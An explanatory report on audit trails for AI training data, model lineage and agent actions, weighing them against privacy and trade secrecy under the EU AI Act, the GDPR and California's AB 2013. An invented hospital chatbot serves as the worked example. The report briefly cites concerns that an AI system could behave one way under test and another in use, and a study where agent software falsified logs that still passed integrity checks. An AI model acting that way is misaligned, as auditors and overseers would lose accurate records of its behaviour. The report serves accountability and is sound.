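# Audit trails for AI training, models and agents, and the protection of privacy

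## What an AI audit trail records and whom it can expose

An audit trail is a record of events that an organisation keeps so that someone else can later check what happened. Accountants use one to trace payments, and hospitals use one to see who opened a patient's file. In artificial intelligence, the term covers records of how a developer built a model and what the model did once people began to use it. Regulators, courts and customers want such records because they can answer few of their questions by examining the finished model. It consists of millions or billions of numbers, from which nobody can read the source of a document or the date of an approval. Testing the model from outside also has limits. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) warn in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that a machine-learning system could deceive its auditors as Volkswagen's software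 did in the emissions scandal of 2015, by behaving one way under test and another way in use.

An audit record good enough to check usually contains a lot of sensitive material. A medical model's training data includes information about patients, its conversation logs include information about users, and competitors could learn a good deal from both about how the developer works. Cryptographers and statisticians have devised ways to check a record without reading all of it, but how well these work depends on what the record holds and who is asking.

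Developers already keep many logs, mostly for their own use. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging from audit. Logging helps a programmer find faults and includes whatever the programmer chose to write out, while audit serves someone who must judge, perhaps long afterwards, what a system did and under whose authority. Public documentation differs from both. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, offers templates for describing datasets and models. Such a description covers a dataset or model at one point in time, whereas an audit trail has to show what changed from one description to the next.

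### Three records for one chatbot

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists what developers should record about the kind of model behind chatbots, from data collection to incident handling. The list includes both technical facts and decisions, because an investigator needs to know what changed and who allowed it.

An AI audit trail can contain three kinds of records. Training-data records list each item's source, licence and collection date, and the filters applied to it. Model lineage records list the data, code, settings and earlier models used to make a model, along with its test results and approvals. Agent action records show what an AI agent (a system that acts through tools, such as by sending email or changing a database) did for its users.

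In an invented example, a company called Norvale builds a chatbot for Eastmoor Hospital. The chatbot answers patients' questions, reads their test results and books appointments. Norvale started from another company's general model and trained it further on the hospital's old discharge letters.

| Record | One entry |
|---|---|
| Training data | Item: discharge letter 4417, collection letters-v3. Source: Eastmoor Hospital. Licence: training of medical software only, no onward sharing. Collection date: 12 May 2025. Filters: names, addresses, duplicates. Patient's date of birth: 14 March 1961. |
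| Model lineage | Model: Norvale-Med 2.1. Starting model: a general model, version 3. Data: letters-v3. Code: version 8c1f. Settings: three passes over the data, learning rate 0.00002. Test result: 94% of urgent cases recognised. Approval: clinical safety lead, 3 February 2026, adult patients only. |
| Agent actions | Time: 9 September 2026, 10:02. Model: Norvale-Med 2.1. User: patient 88213. Data consulted: blood test of 7 September. Action: book cardiology appointment for 11 September. Rule check: passed. Approval: patient's confirmation. Result: appointment booked. |

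(The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model's numbers.) The shared identifiers let an investigator trace a bad booking to Norvale-Med 2.1, then to letters-v3, and then to individual letters.

### Who reads the records, and about whom

A publisher who suspects that a developer copied its books needs only the sources and licences in the training-data record. The hospital, as Norvale's customer, cares more about lineage. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, note that a customer who reaches a model only over the internet cannot tell whether the provider has swapped in a cheaper one. Regulators may ask for any of the three records, under legal duties that differ from place to place, and courts may ask for whatever bears on the dispute before them. If governments ever agree to limit the training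 of powerful models, each will want to check the others' lineage records, and they will trust each other much less than a hospital trusts its supplier.

Incident investigators need to see the widest range of records. Ojewale and colleagues describe a case similar to Norvale's, in which a health system uses an assistant to draft visit notes and its safety office later notices that patients with abnormal results received late follow-up. The office has to find out which version of the assistant ran each day, what standing instructions it had, how often clinicians accepted drafts almost unedited, and who approved the wider rollout. They note that in many current deployments these details are scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and email threads.

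No single document will satisfy all these readers. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) makes the same point about corporate reporting on AI, where investors, governments, civil society groups and researchers each have different decisions to make. This is useful for audit trails, because a developer has no reason to give readers the parts of a record they don't need.

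Most of the people described in the records never read them. Letter 4417 concerns a patient who never dealt with Norvale and who might be identified by a birth date and a rare diagnosis, even without a name. A rival could also learn from this entry where Norvale gets its letters and how it cleans them. The lineage entry contains almost nothing about patients, but it reveals part of how Norvale built its model and points to the employee who approved the release. The log of agent actions exposes the patient's health. A fuller version would also expose the doctor's calendar and anyone the patient mentioned.

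Agent logs also capture information that nobody meant to record. *Soei* (2026) examined five months of one developer's work with AI agents and found strings resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records from 16 of 45 sessions. Only 44 of those records were the developer's own prompts. The rest were 654 agent messages and 628 tool inputs, because agents repeat secrets they have come across. The total overstates the number of secrets, since the high-confidence matches contained only five distinct keys, but it shows that a single key can end up in many records.

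### Personal privacy and trade secrecy

"Confidentiality" can refer to personal privacy or trade secrecy, though developers and their critics often speak of it as one interest. Personal privacy belongs to the data subject, the person whom the data is about. Norvale cannot waive it on a patient's behalf, and the patient may have a legal right to demand deletion. A trade secret belongs to the company, which may share it with anyone on whatever terms it can get, but loses the secret once it becomes public.

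A measure that protects patients' privacy may do nothing to protect the company's confidential information, and vice versa. If Norvale removes the birth dates from its letters, patients gain some privacy, but the company's list of suppliers is just as exposed as before. A non-disclosure agreement keeps the auditor from sharing the learning rate with Norvale's rivals, but the auditor is still an outsider who reads the patients' letters.

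Recent publications disagree about whether to log an agent's written reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that leaves it out to protect intellectual property and privacy, because the reasoning varies between models, and because some providers may forbid customers to log it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises agent developers to record reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected. An investigator who wants to know why the chatbot chose cardiology would want the reasoning logged, but the patient might not.

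Secrecy can also be a pretext. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that some organisations deliberately obscure their processes and invoke trade secrets to keep external auditors away from models and datasets. An auditor who is refused access should ask whose interests the developer claims to be protecting. If it claims to be protecting patients, it should be able to do so by concealing their identities while still giving the auditor access.

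### Four properties that pull against each other

A record has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since they were recorded. It has completeness if it contains everything it should, and confidentiality if only people entitled to an entry can read it. It allows deletion if its keeper can remove a person's data when the law or the person requires it.

Integrity is the easiest to get, and people readily mistake it for completeness. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the difference on a coding agent. They made the software that runs the agent falsify its log while writing it. In 14 runs it left out a reply by the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The log carried a hash chain, a seal that reveals any later change to an entry. The seal verified on all 28 logs, because nobody had changed the entries after the software wrote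 them.

Checking that a log is complete requires a second record kept by someone else. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent whose signed log lists three emails while the company's mail gateway shows four. The gateway's list reveals the missing email, but it is also another file containing recipients' names, so Zhao wants such second records to keep only the fields that a check requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log may hold the user's whole task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and personal data it retrieved, which makes the log worth stealing. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that keeping everything does not guarantee an answer, since a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient.

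Redacting an audit log can remove evidence needed to correct an agent's errors while still leaving people identifiable. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested redaction on artificial workflows in which an agent handles several customers' data and sometimes makes errors, such as returning the wrong customer's records. Given the raw log, a diagnostic program ended with correct output in all 210 faulty runs. After a filter removed everything shaped like an email address, a phone number or a similar identifier, the program did so in only 140, because the filter had also removed the evidence of whose records were whose. The filter missed identifiers in other forms, and a matching program could still single out the customer in 225 of 240 runs.

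Better methods, such as replacing each identifier with a consistent pseudonym, kept all the repairs and defeated the matching program. But an attacker who knew how many rows of data each customer had could still name the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs under each of the 15 ways of preparing the log. Removing certain counts from one of the better versions stopped that attack without reducing the number of repairs the original program made. At Norvale, a patient with an unusual number of blood tests could likewise stand out in a log with no names in it.

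Deletion conflicts with integrity almost by definition, since removing an entry is a change and the seal exists to reveal changes. The conflict is sharpest on a blockchain, a shared database that many computers copy. In its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, finds that data on a blockchain will in most cases stay there with no practical way to delete it. It adds that technical impossibility does not excuse a breach of the law. Deletion also damages completeness. An auditor who finds a gap where letter 4417 was cannot tell, without further evidence, whether Norvale honoured a patient's request or hid a letter it had no licence to use.

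### Hashes, salts, commitments and signatures

Most ways of easing these conflicts use a hash, a short value that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a way to calculate the data from the hash. Norvale can therefore hash letter 4417 on the day it arrives and give the hash to an auditor. Two years later the auditor hashes the letter again. If the two hashes differ, the letter has changed. For millions of letters, Norvale would combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single top value that changes if any letter changes.

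An attacker who cannot calculate back can still guess. Suppose Norvale removes the birth date from the entry and publishes a plain hash of it instead. A century contains

100 × 365.25 ≈ 36,500 dates.

The attacker hashes each possible birthday and compares the results with the published hash to find the patient's birthday. On a laptop this takes well under a second. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) note that a hashed Social Security number, which has nine digits, can be recovered the same way in seconds.

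A hash hides its input only if the possible inputs are all equally likely and too many to try, according to *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (2017), a critique of a scheme by the UK's statistics office for linking people's records. The paper puts the minimum at 2¹¹² possibilities, roughly a 5 followed by 33 zeros. A birth date has only about 2¹⁵ possible values, or roughly 33,000.

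The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook its visitors' hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing, and that this told Facebook who was seeking help with their mental health. Even a hash that nobody reverses can do harm, because it stays the same across records, which lets a company track a person.

The cure is to add something that nobody can guess. Norvale draws a long random value, called a salt, and hashes it together with the date:

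h = H(salt ‖ 14 March 1961)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces end to end. With a salt of 128 bits, the attacker faces 36,500 × 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 10⁴³, too many for any computer to try. This holds only while the salt stays secret. Norvale also needs a fresh salt for every entry; otherwise two patients with the same birthday would have the same hash, and anyone who learned the salt could attack the whole collection. An auditor with a right to check the date receives the date and the salt, computes the hash and compares it with the recorded one. The EDPB recommends using a salt or secret key, stored away from the blockchain, and regards plain hashes as generally insufficient for personal data on a public blockchain. It still counts the salted hash as personal data.

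Used in this way, a salted hash is a simple form of commitment, a published value that fixes hidden data. According to Balan and colleagues, a commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that nobody can later open it to different data. Norvale could commit to its list of training sources on the day training starts and open the commitment for a regulator a year later, which would prove that it had not changed the list in between. The commitment could not show whether the list was accurate to begin with.

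A commitment also does not show who made it, so Norvale needs a digital signature for that. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. A program computes a signature from the private key and a document, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits exactly that document. Forging a signature on a new document without the private key is computationally infeasible. If Eastmoor Hospital signs each letter before handing it over, Norvale cannot invent letters and attribute them to the hospital. But the check covers the whole document, so if Norvale deletes the birth date to protect the patient, the hospital's signature will no longer pass the check.

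Two other tools let an auditor or the public learn something from data that stays hidden. A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify a statement about hidden data, such as that every letter in a collection carries a valid hospital signature, without learning anything else about the data. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result, and a number called epsilon sets that limit.

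## What the law requires to be recorded, published, kept secret and deleted

Laws on AI records serve different purposes, and a developer may have to obey several at once. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to create and keep records so that authorities can trace what an AI system did. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what the same companies may collect about people and how long they may keep it. California requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging that requirement in court.

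### Logs, files and summaries under the AI Act

Most of the record-keeping duties in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or controls a safety function in a lift. Norvale's chatbot would be high-risk if Eastmoor Hospital used it to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but largely leaves the choice of events to the company. The log must help people notice risks and substantial changes to the system. It must also help the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor how the system works. Article 12 sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance,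 for example by their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act therefore sets its most specific logging rules for the most intrusive logs, since the input that produced a match will often be a picture of someone's face.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months can be too short for an investigation. A patient who discovers after a year that the chatbot sent them to the wrong clinic may find that Eastmoor has already deleted the log. Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation of how it built the system for ten years after the system goes on the market.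 This documentation must cover where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. Article 12 does not require a hash chain, a signature or a second copy held by someone else, so its text alone does not stop a company from keeping a log that it can edit unnoticed.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments passed in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, had commented on the Commission's proposal in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They accepted some of the reasons for a delay but worried about its effect on fundamental rights. A provider that concludes that its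 system poses no significant risk, even though it is of a listed type, has to register that conclusion in a public EU database. The EDPB and EDPS opposed a plan to drop this duty, arguing that providers would be tempted to exempt themselves without much thought.

Providers of general-purpose models, the kind on which Norvale built its chatbot, have a separate duty that the postponement does not affect. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The provider names the large public datasets it used and says whether it also used licensed data, user data or synthetic data (data generated by a computer, often by another AI model). For scraped websites, it lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though a small company may list fewer. It reports the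 size of its text data as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), a 10,000-fold difference. A publisher may learn from the summary that a developer scraped a particular site, but not which of the publisher's books were there.

Authorities can demand much more information than the public sees, and Article 78 protects what they receive. Regulators and everyone else who helps apply the Act must respect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task and must delete it once they no longer need it, which are limits similar to those the GDPR imposes on companies.

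### How the GDPR limits the same records

The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, which includes most logs of what an AI system did for its users. Its data minimisation principle allows a company to hold only personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. Its storage limitation principle prohibits the company from keeping that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. People have the right to get a copy of the data a company holds about them and, in many situations, to have it erased.

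The two laws conflict less over deletion than they first appear to. Suppose the six-month duty applies to Eastmoor's chatbot, and a patient asks the hospital in the third month to erase the log of a booking. Eastmoor can refuse, because the right to erasure does not apply to data that a company must keep under another law or needs for a legal claim. If the patient asks again after a year and no claim is expected, Eastmoor needs another reason for having kept the entry, and the chance that logs might be useful one day is not enough. Courts can also order a company to preserve logs it would otherwise delete, as happened to OpenAI in its dispute with *The New York Times*.

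The right of access can also help with auditing. Patient 88213 can ask Eastmoor which data the chatbot consulted before it booked the cardiology appointment, and compare the answer with what happened. The patient could spot an invented blood test faster than most outside auditors. The hospital may withhold parts that would expose other people or trade secrets, but it should not refuse the whole request on those grounds.

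Deciding how much detail to log is harder. Article 12 requires logging events "relevant" to identifying risks. A cautious engineer could argue that almost anything might be relevant, including the full text of every conversation, but a privacy officer would want proof that each field serves a purpose. According to the EDPB and EDPS, the Board and the Commission were working in January 2026 on joint guidelines about how the two laws interact, planned for later that year.

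### What developers should note down when they scrape the web

Many developers gather training text by web scraping, which means using programs to copy web pages. The people described on those pages usually don't know this is happening. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) explain how private companies can scrape the web without breaking the GDPR. The Board adopted them as a draft for public consultation in July 2026.

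The GDPR normally requires a company to tell people that it has their data, but the EDPB accepts that this can take disproportionate effort. In one of its examples, a developer that collects 20 years of posts from social media and forums, without names or other direct identifiers, does not have to contact the thousands or millions of people concerned. In another, a developer that copies the discussions of a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, has to inform each of them.

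A developer that cannot contact people individually must publish the information instead. The notice must identify the sources precisely and describe the crawler that visited the pages. If a complete list of sources is impossible, the developer should list as many as it can, say what types it left out and explain why. Where possible, the draft also recommends publishing a searchable list of domains and individual web addresses, with the date or period of collection. It recommends that developers record when they scraped each piece of data, so that they can show how current it is. A developer that obtained its dataset from another company should tell people how to reach that company. These disclosures go beyond what the AI Act's template requires, and publishers and private individuals could use them.

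A searchable list of web addresses creates a privacy risk because the address of a social media profile often contains a person's name. A list meant to help people check whether a developer took their data would also help strangers find information about those people. A developer could reduce the risk by publishing only domains and letting people look up a specific address, but it would then have to run a lookup service and prevent anyone from using it to extract the whole list.

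The draft's other main requirement is that developers avoid collecting unnecessary data. Before collecting data, a developer should define precise criteria, consider using synthetic data instead, and filter out categories it does not need, such as bank transactions and locations. It should skip sites used mainly by children and sites whose owners clearly oppose scraping, for instance through a robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers may not visit. During collection, it should remove items with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers. Such a filter can miss a lot, as Xu and colleagues found with agent logs.

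Some privacy protections create new personal records. The EDPB suggests an opt-out list that people could join, even before scraping begins, by giving details that identify them on particular websites. To exclude their posts, the developer would have to hold their names or usernames, possibly including those of people it previously had no data about. A developer that doesn't need to identify people, however, does not have to collect extra information just to answer their requests. The rights of access and erasure then do not apply unless a person supplies enough detail to be found. Removing names therefore protects people from exposure but makes it harder for them to check what a company did with their data.

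The strictest rules concern what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. Companies may not process such data without a specific exception, but any large scrape will pick up some of it, and nobody can be sure how much until afterwards. The Board draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice applied the ban to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Similar reasoning might apply to a developer that collected sensitive data unintentionally, but only if it filtered beforehand, deletes such data as soon as it finds any, tests whether the model reveals it and monitors what the finished system produces. The developer must also be able to demonstrate that these measures work, though it can hardly keep the deleted data as evidence. An auditor could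 examine the filter's rules and a count of the items it removed, although neither would show what the filter missed.

### Holding sensitive data to check for bias

An auditor who wants to know whether an AI system treats ethnic groups equally needs to know who belongs to which group. Norvale's test record shows that its model recognised 94% of urgent cases. This could mean 94% for everybody. It could also mean 95.5% for nine-tenths of the patients and 80.5% for a minority who make up the remaining tenth, because

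0.9 × 95.5% + 0.1 × 80.5% = 94%.

Norvale cannot tell the difference without a record of ethnic origin, which privacy law discourages companies from holding.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data where "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias. The provider had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It had to restrict access, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it had corrected the bias. It also could not give other parties access to the data. These limits protect patients, but they may leave an outside auditor relying on a result that the provider calculated alone.

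The Digital Omnibus replaces this provision with a new Article 4a. The Commission's November 2025 proposal extended the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, with safeguards, and dropped the word "strictly". The EDPB and EDPS supported the extension in principle, because systems outside the high-risk list can also harm people and undetected bias may hurt many more people than the check itself exposes. But they wanted strict necessity restored for every system, and the permission for systems outside the list limited to cases where the bias could do serious harm. They also asked for concrete examples of such systems, because the proposal gave none, and for clearer wording on whether companies were required or only allowed to check for bias.

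The regulators' caution seems justified. A hospital chatbot that overlooks urgent cases in one ethnic group could lead to deaths, and no one can find the problem without data on patients' ethnicity. The maker of a film-recommendation service seems to have less reason to collect its customers' ethnic origin, and a loosely worded permission could help such companies justify building a sensitive database. A strict test would still let the hospital check its chatbot, because the hospital could easily meet it.

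### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to the Californian public, free or paid, if the system has been released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The developer must post on its website a "high-level summary" of the system's training datasets, covering twelve topics. The law exempts systems used solely for security, for operating aircraft, or for national defence by federal bodies. It has no exemption for small companies.

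The table shows what Norvale might publish if it offered its chatbot to patients in California.

| Topic | Norvale's invented answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Eastmoor Hospital |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | Teaches the model how doctors describe illnesses |
| Number of data points | 100,000 to 500,000 letters |
| Types of data points | Hospital discharge letters |
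| Copyrighted or other protected material, or all public domain | Contains copyrighted material |
| Bought or licensed | Licensed |
| Personal information | Yes |
| Aggregate consumer information | No |
| Cleaning or processing, and why | Removed names and addresses for privacy, and duplicates for quality |
| Period of collection | May 2025, finished |
| Date of first use | June 2025 |
| Synthetic data | None |

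None of the twelve answers exposes an individual patient, but several would interest a competitor, especially the first. AB 2013 therefore poses little risk to personal privacy, and the dispute over it is about trade secrets.

An earlier version of California's AB 2013 required a description of each dataset. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, lawmakers chose a "high-level summary" instead because a developer's selection of datasets might itself be proprietary, but they did not define how detailed the summary must be. The firm points out that a developer might list its sources without saying who supplied which dataset, and doubts that this would serve the law's purpose. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law contains no provision to protect trade secrets. The law also sets no penalties of its own,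 and the state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

### The trade-secret and free-speech claims in xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no secrets. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

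The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims that the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It argues that if rivals knew the sources, they would obtain the same data, and xAI would lose an advantage in which it began investing in 2023, before the bill existed. In xAI's example, many developers might get legal data from court websites, but one that also uses a less obvious collection could end up with a better model.

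xAI concedes more than its rhetoric suggests. For some topics, such as whether the data includes personal information, it objects only if the state wants more than a "yes" or "no". That leaves sources, sizes, data types, purposes and the details of cleaning as the real area of dispute.

The second claim rests on freedom of speech, which in US law includes the freedom not to speak. Courts judge laws that compel speech by several tests, some stricter than others. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is tightly fitted to it. Under the intermediate test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. A milder test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, covers purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product, and requires the state to show that the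 rule is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. xAI argued that AB 2013 would fail even the intermediate test, because consumers care how a model performs and only competitors can use details of its training data. It also argued that the law is too vague to obey, since it defines neither "dataset" nor how long a summary should be.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap. A company must describe a trade secret well enough to prove that it exists, which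 risks revealing it. Courts can keep such evidence under seal, however, so xAI could have been more specific without telling its rivals.

The judge came closer to agreeing with xAI on free speech. The judge considered the disclosures probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and so applied the intermediate test. The judge found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from them, but had too little evidence to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the conclusion that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than an injunction requires. xAI weakened its claim that the law was vague by using the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

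xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which cannot justify compelled speech. In its reply brief, Popular AI reports, it added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. California answered that the summaries are factual product information, that they help people compare systems and see where biases might come from, and that xAI still had not named a specific secret it would have to reveal.

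Supporters of the state compared the summary to the list of ingredients on food. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) points out that the law does not require developers to disclose the datasets themselves, algorithms or source code. The comparison works well for a model trained on the same public web pages as its competitors, but less well where a developer has found an unusual source, because listing the ingredients may then reveal most of the recipe. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, also supported California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about products.

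The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair, because the law's list of topics is expressly not exhaustive. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Until it rules, the duty to publish remains in force and the lower court proceedings are on hold.

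The ruling could affect many other laws. xAI wants the *Zauderer* test limited to rules against misleading advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI warns that this would call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which also require transparency from AI developers, as well as disclosure rules in finance and other fields. A narrower ruling might depend on who receives the information. AB 2013 makes all the required disclosures public, and xAI complains that it has no way to mark anything as confidential. Under the EU's rules, a regulator can see the details while the public gets a summary. California could do the same, but consumers would then have to rely on the regulator to read the files.

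### How much the published summaries reveal

The summaries published so far are very general. OpenAI's covers the company's systems together and divides its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to about 2018. xAI's summary also lists broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. The two summaries are much more alike than the companies' positions on the law, and it is hard to see how a rival could use either one to copy a model. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, was trained on one of their drawings. A summary may give the illustrator a source and a period to look into, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

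The researcher Will Orr argues that summaries of this kind hide the decisions that matter. Norvale's table, for example, records that Norvale removed duplicates, but not how similar two letters had to be before one was deleted. If the threshold was loose, Norvale may have deleted many routine letters about a common illness, which would distort the model's estimates of how often it occurs. The table also omits which hospitals Norvale approached and rejected, why it stopped collecting in May, and who decided that a birth date could stay in. An audit trail of the kind Ojewale and colleagues propose would record who made such decisions. These decisions would interest a rival at least as much as the names of the sources, so a developer often has most reason to withhold the details that would make a summary more useful to an auditor.

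A more detailed list may still be incomplete. In a copyright case against Meta in September 2026, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as material used to train its AI. The judge said that the chance of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The magazines' publishers could challenge the list because they were already in court and could question Meta about it, which someone reading a summary on a company's website cannot do.

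## Tamper-evident records of training data and model lineage

Meta produced its list of nine magazine issues during a lawsuit, when it already knew what the publishers were looking for. A developer that commits to its list before anyone complains has much less opportunity to adjust it. It can commit without showing anyone the data by publishing one short value that covers every document in the training set.

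### Committing to a dataset without publishing it

Suppose Norvale wants to commit to eight discharge letters. It draws a separate random salt for each letter and hashes each letter together with its salt, which gives eight hashes, h₁ to h₈. The scheme in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also puts each item's source, licence and preprocessing into the hash, so that a developer cannot quietly change the licence later. Norvale then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains:

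- h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈
- h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄) and h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈)
- root = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈)

Finally, Norvale signs the root and sends it to an outside timestamping service, which signs it together with the current time. The timestamp shows that the commitment existed by that date. Norvale publishes the root and both signatures, and keeps the letters and salts private.

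A year later, an auditor who has a copy of letter 5 asks whether it was in the set. Norvale sends the salt for letter 5 and a membership proof of three hashes: h₆, h₇₈ and h₁₋₄. The auditor then works up the tree:

1. Hash letter 5 with its salt to get h₅.
2. Compute h₅₆ = H(h₅ ‖ h₆).
3. Compute h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈).
4. Compute H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈) and compare it with the published root.

If the values match, letter 5 was in the set. To fake the proof for another letter, Norvale would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256. The auditor sees none of the other letters, and the salt in h₆ prevents the auditor from testing guesses about letter 6.

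Each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 30 levels above the documents holds

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 records,

and a membership proof for any of them takes 30 × 32 = 960 bytes, less than a page of text. The developer has to hash the whole dataset once and store the salts, which at 16 bytes each come to about 17 gigabytes.

A publisher may instead want proof that its novel was not in the training set. The tree above cannot provide this, because the novel could be anywhere in it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) proposes a zero-knowledge set, a commitment that lets the developer prove that a document is or is not in the set without revealing the other documents. In the usual design, a secret key determines where each document belongs in the tree, and the developer can prove that it calculated a document's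 place correctly without revealing the key. The developer can then show that the novel's place is empty, which proves that the novel is not in the set.

Either answer applies only to an exact copy. Removing a page header from the novel changes its hash completely, so a developer could prove that the publisher's file was absent even though it had trained on the same novel from another website. The two sides would have to agree on how to standardise the text before hashing it, and even then a lightly edited copy would not match.

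### Hash chains and public logs

A finished dataset stays the same, but a lineage record grows as the developer trains, tests and updates its models. The simplest way to protect a growing record is a hash chain, in which each new link is the hash of the previous link and the new entry:

linkₙ = H(linkₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Changing an early entry changes every later link, so an auditor who noted the latest link in March can tell in June whether Norvale has rewritten anything from before March. But if nobody outside Norvale has noted a link, Norvale can change an entry and recompute the chain unnoticed. Checking a single old entry is also slow, because the auditor has to recompute every link after it.

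A transparency log is a public record that its keeper can only add entries to. It uses a Merkle tree to make checking faster. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which grew out of the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. An attacker with a false certificate can impersonate a bank. Public logs let the bank find a certificate it never requested, although they do not prevent anyone from issuing a false one.

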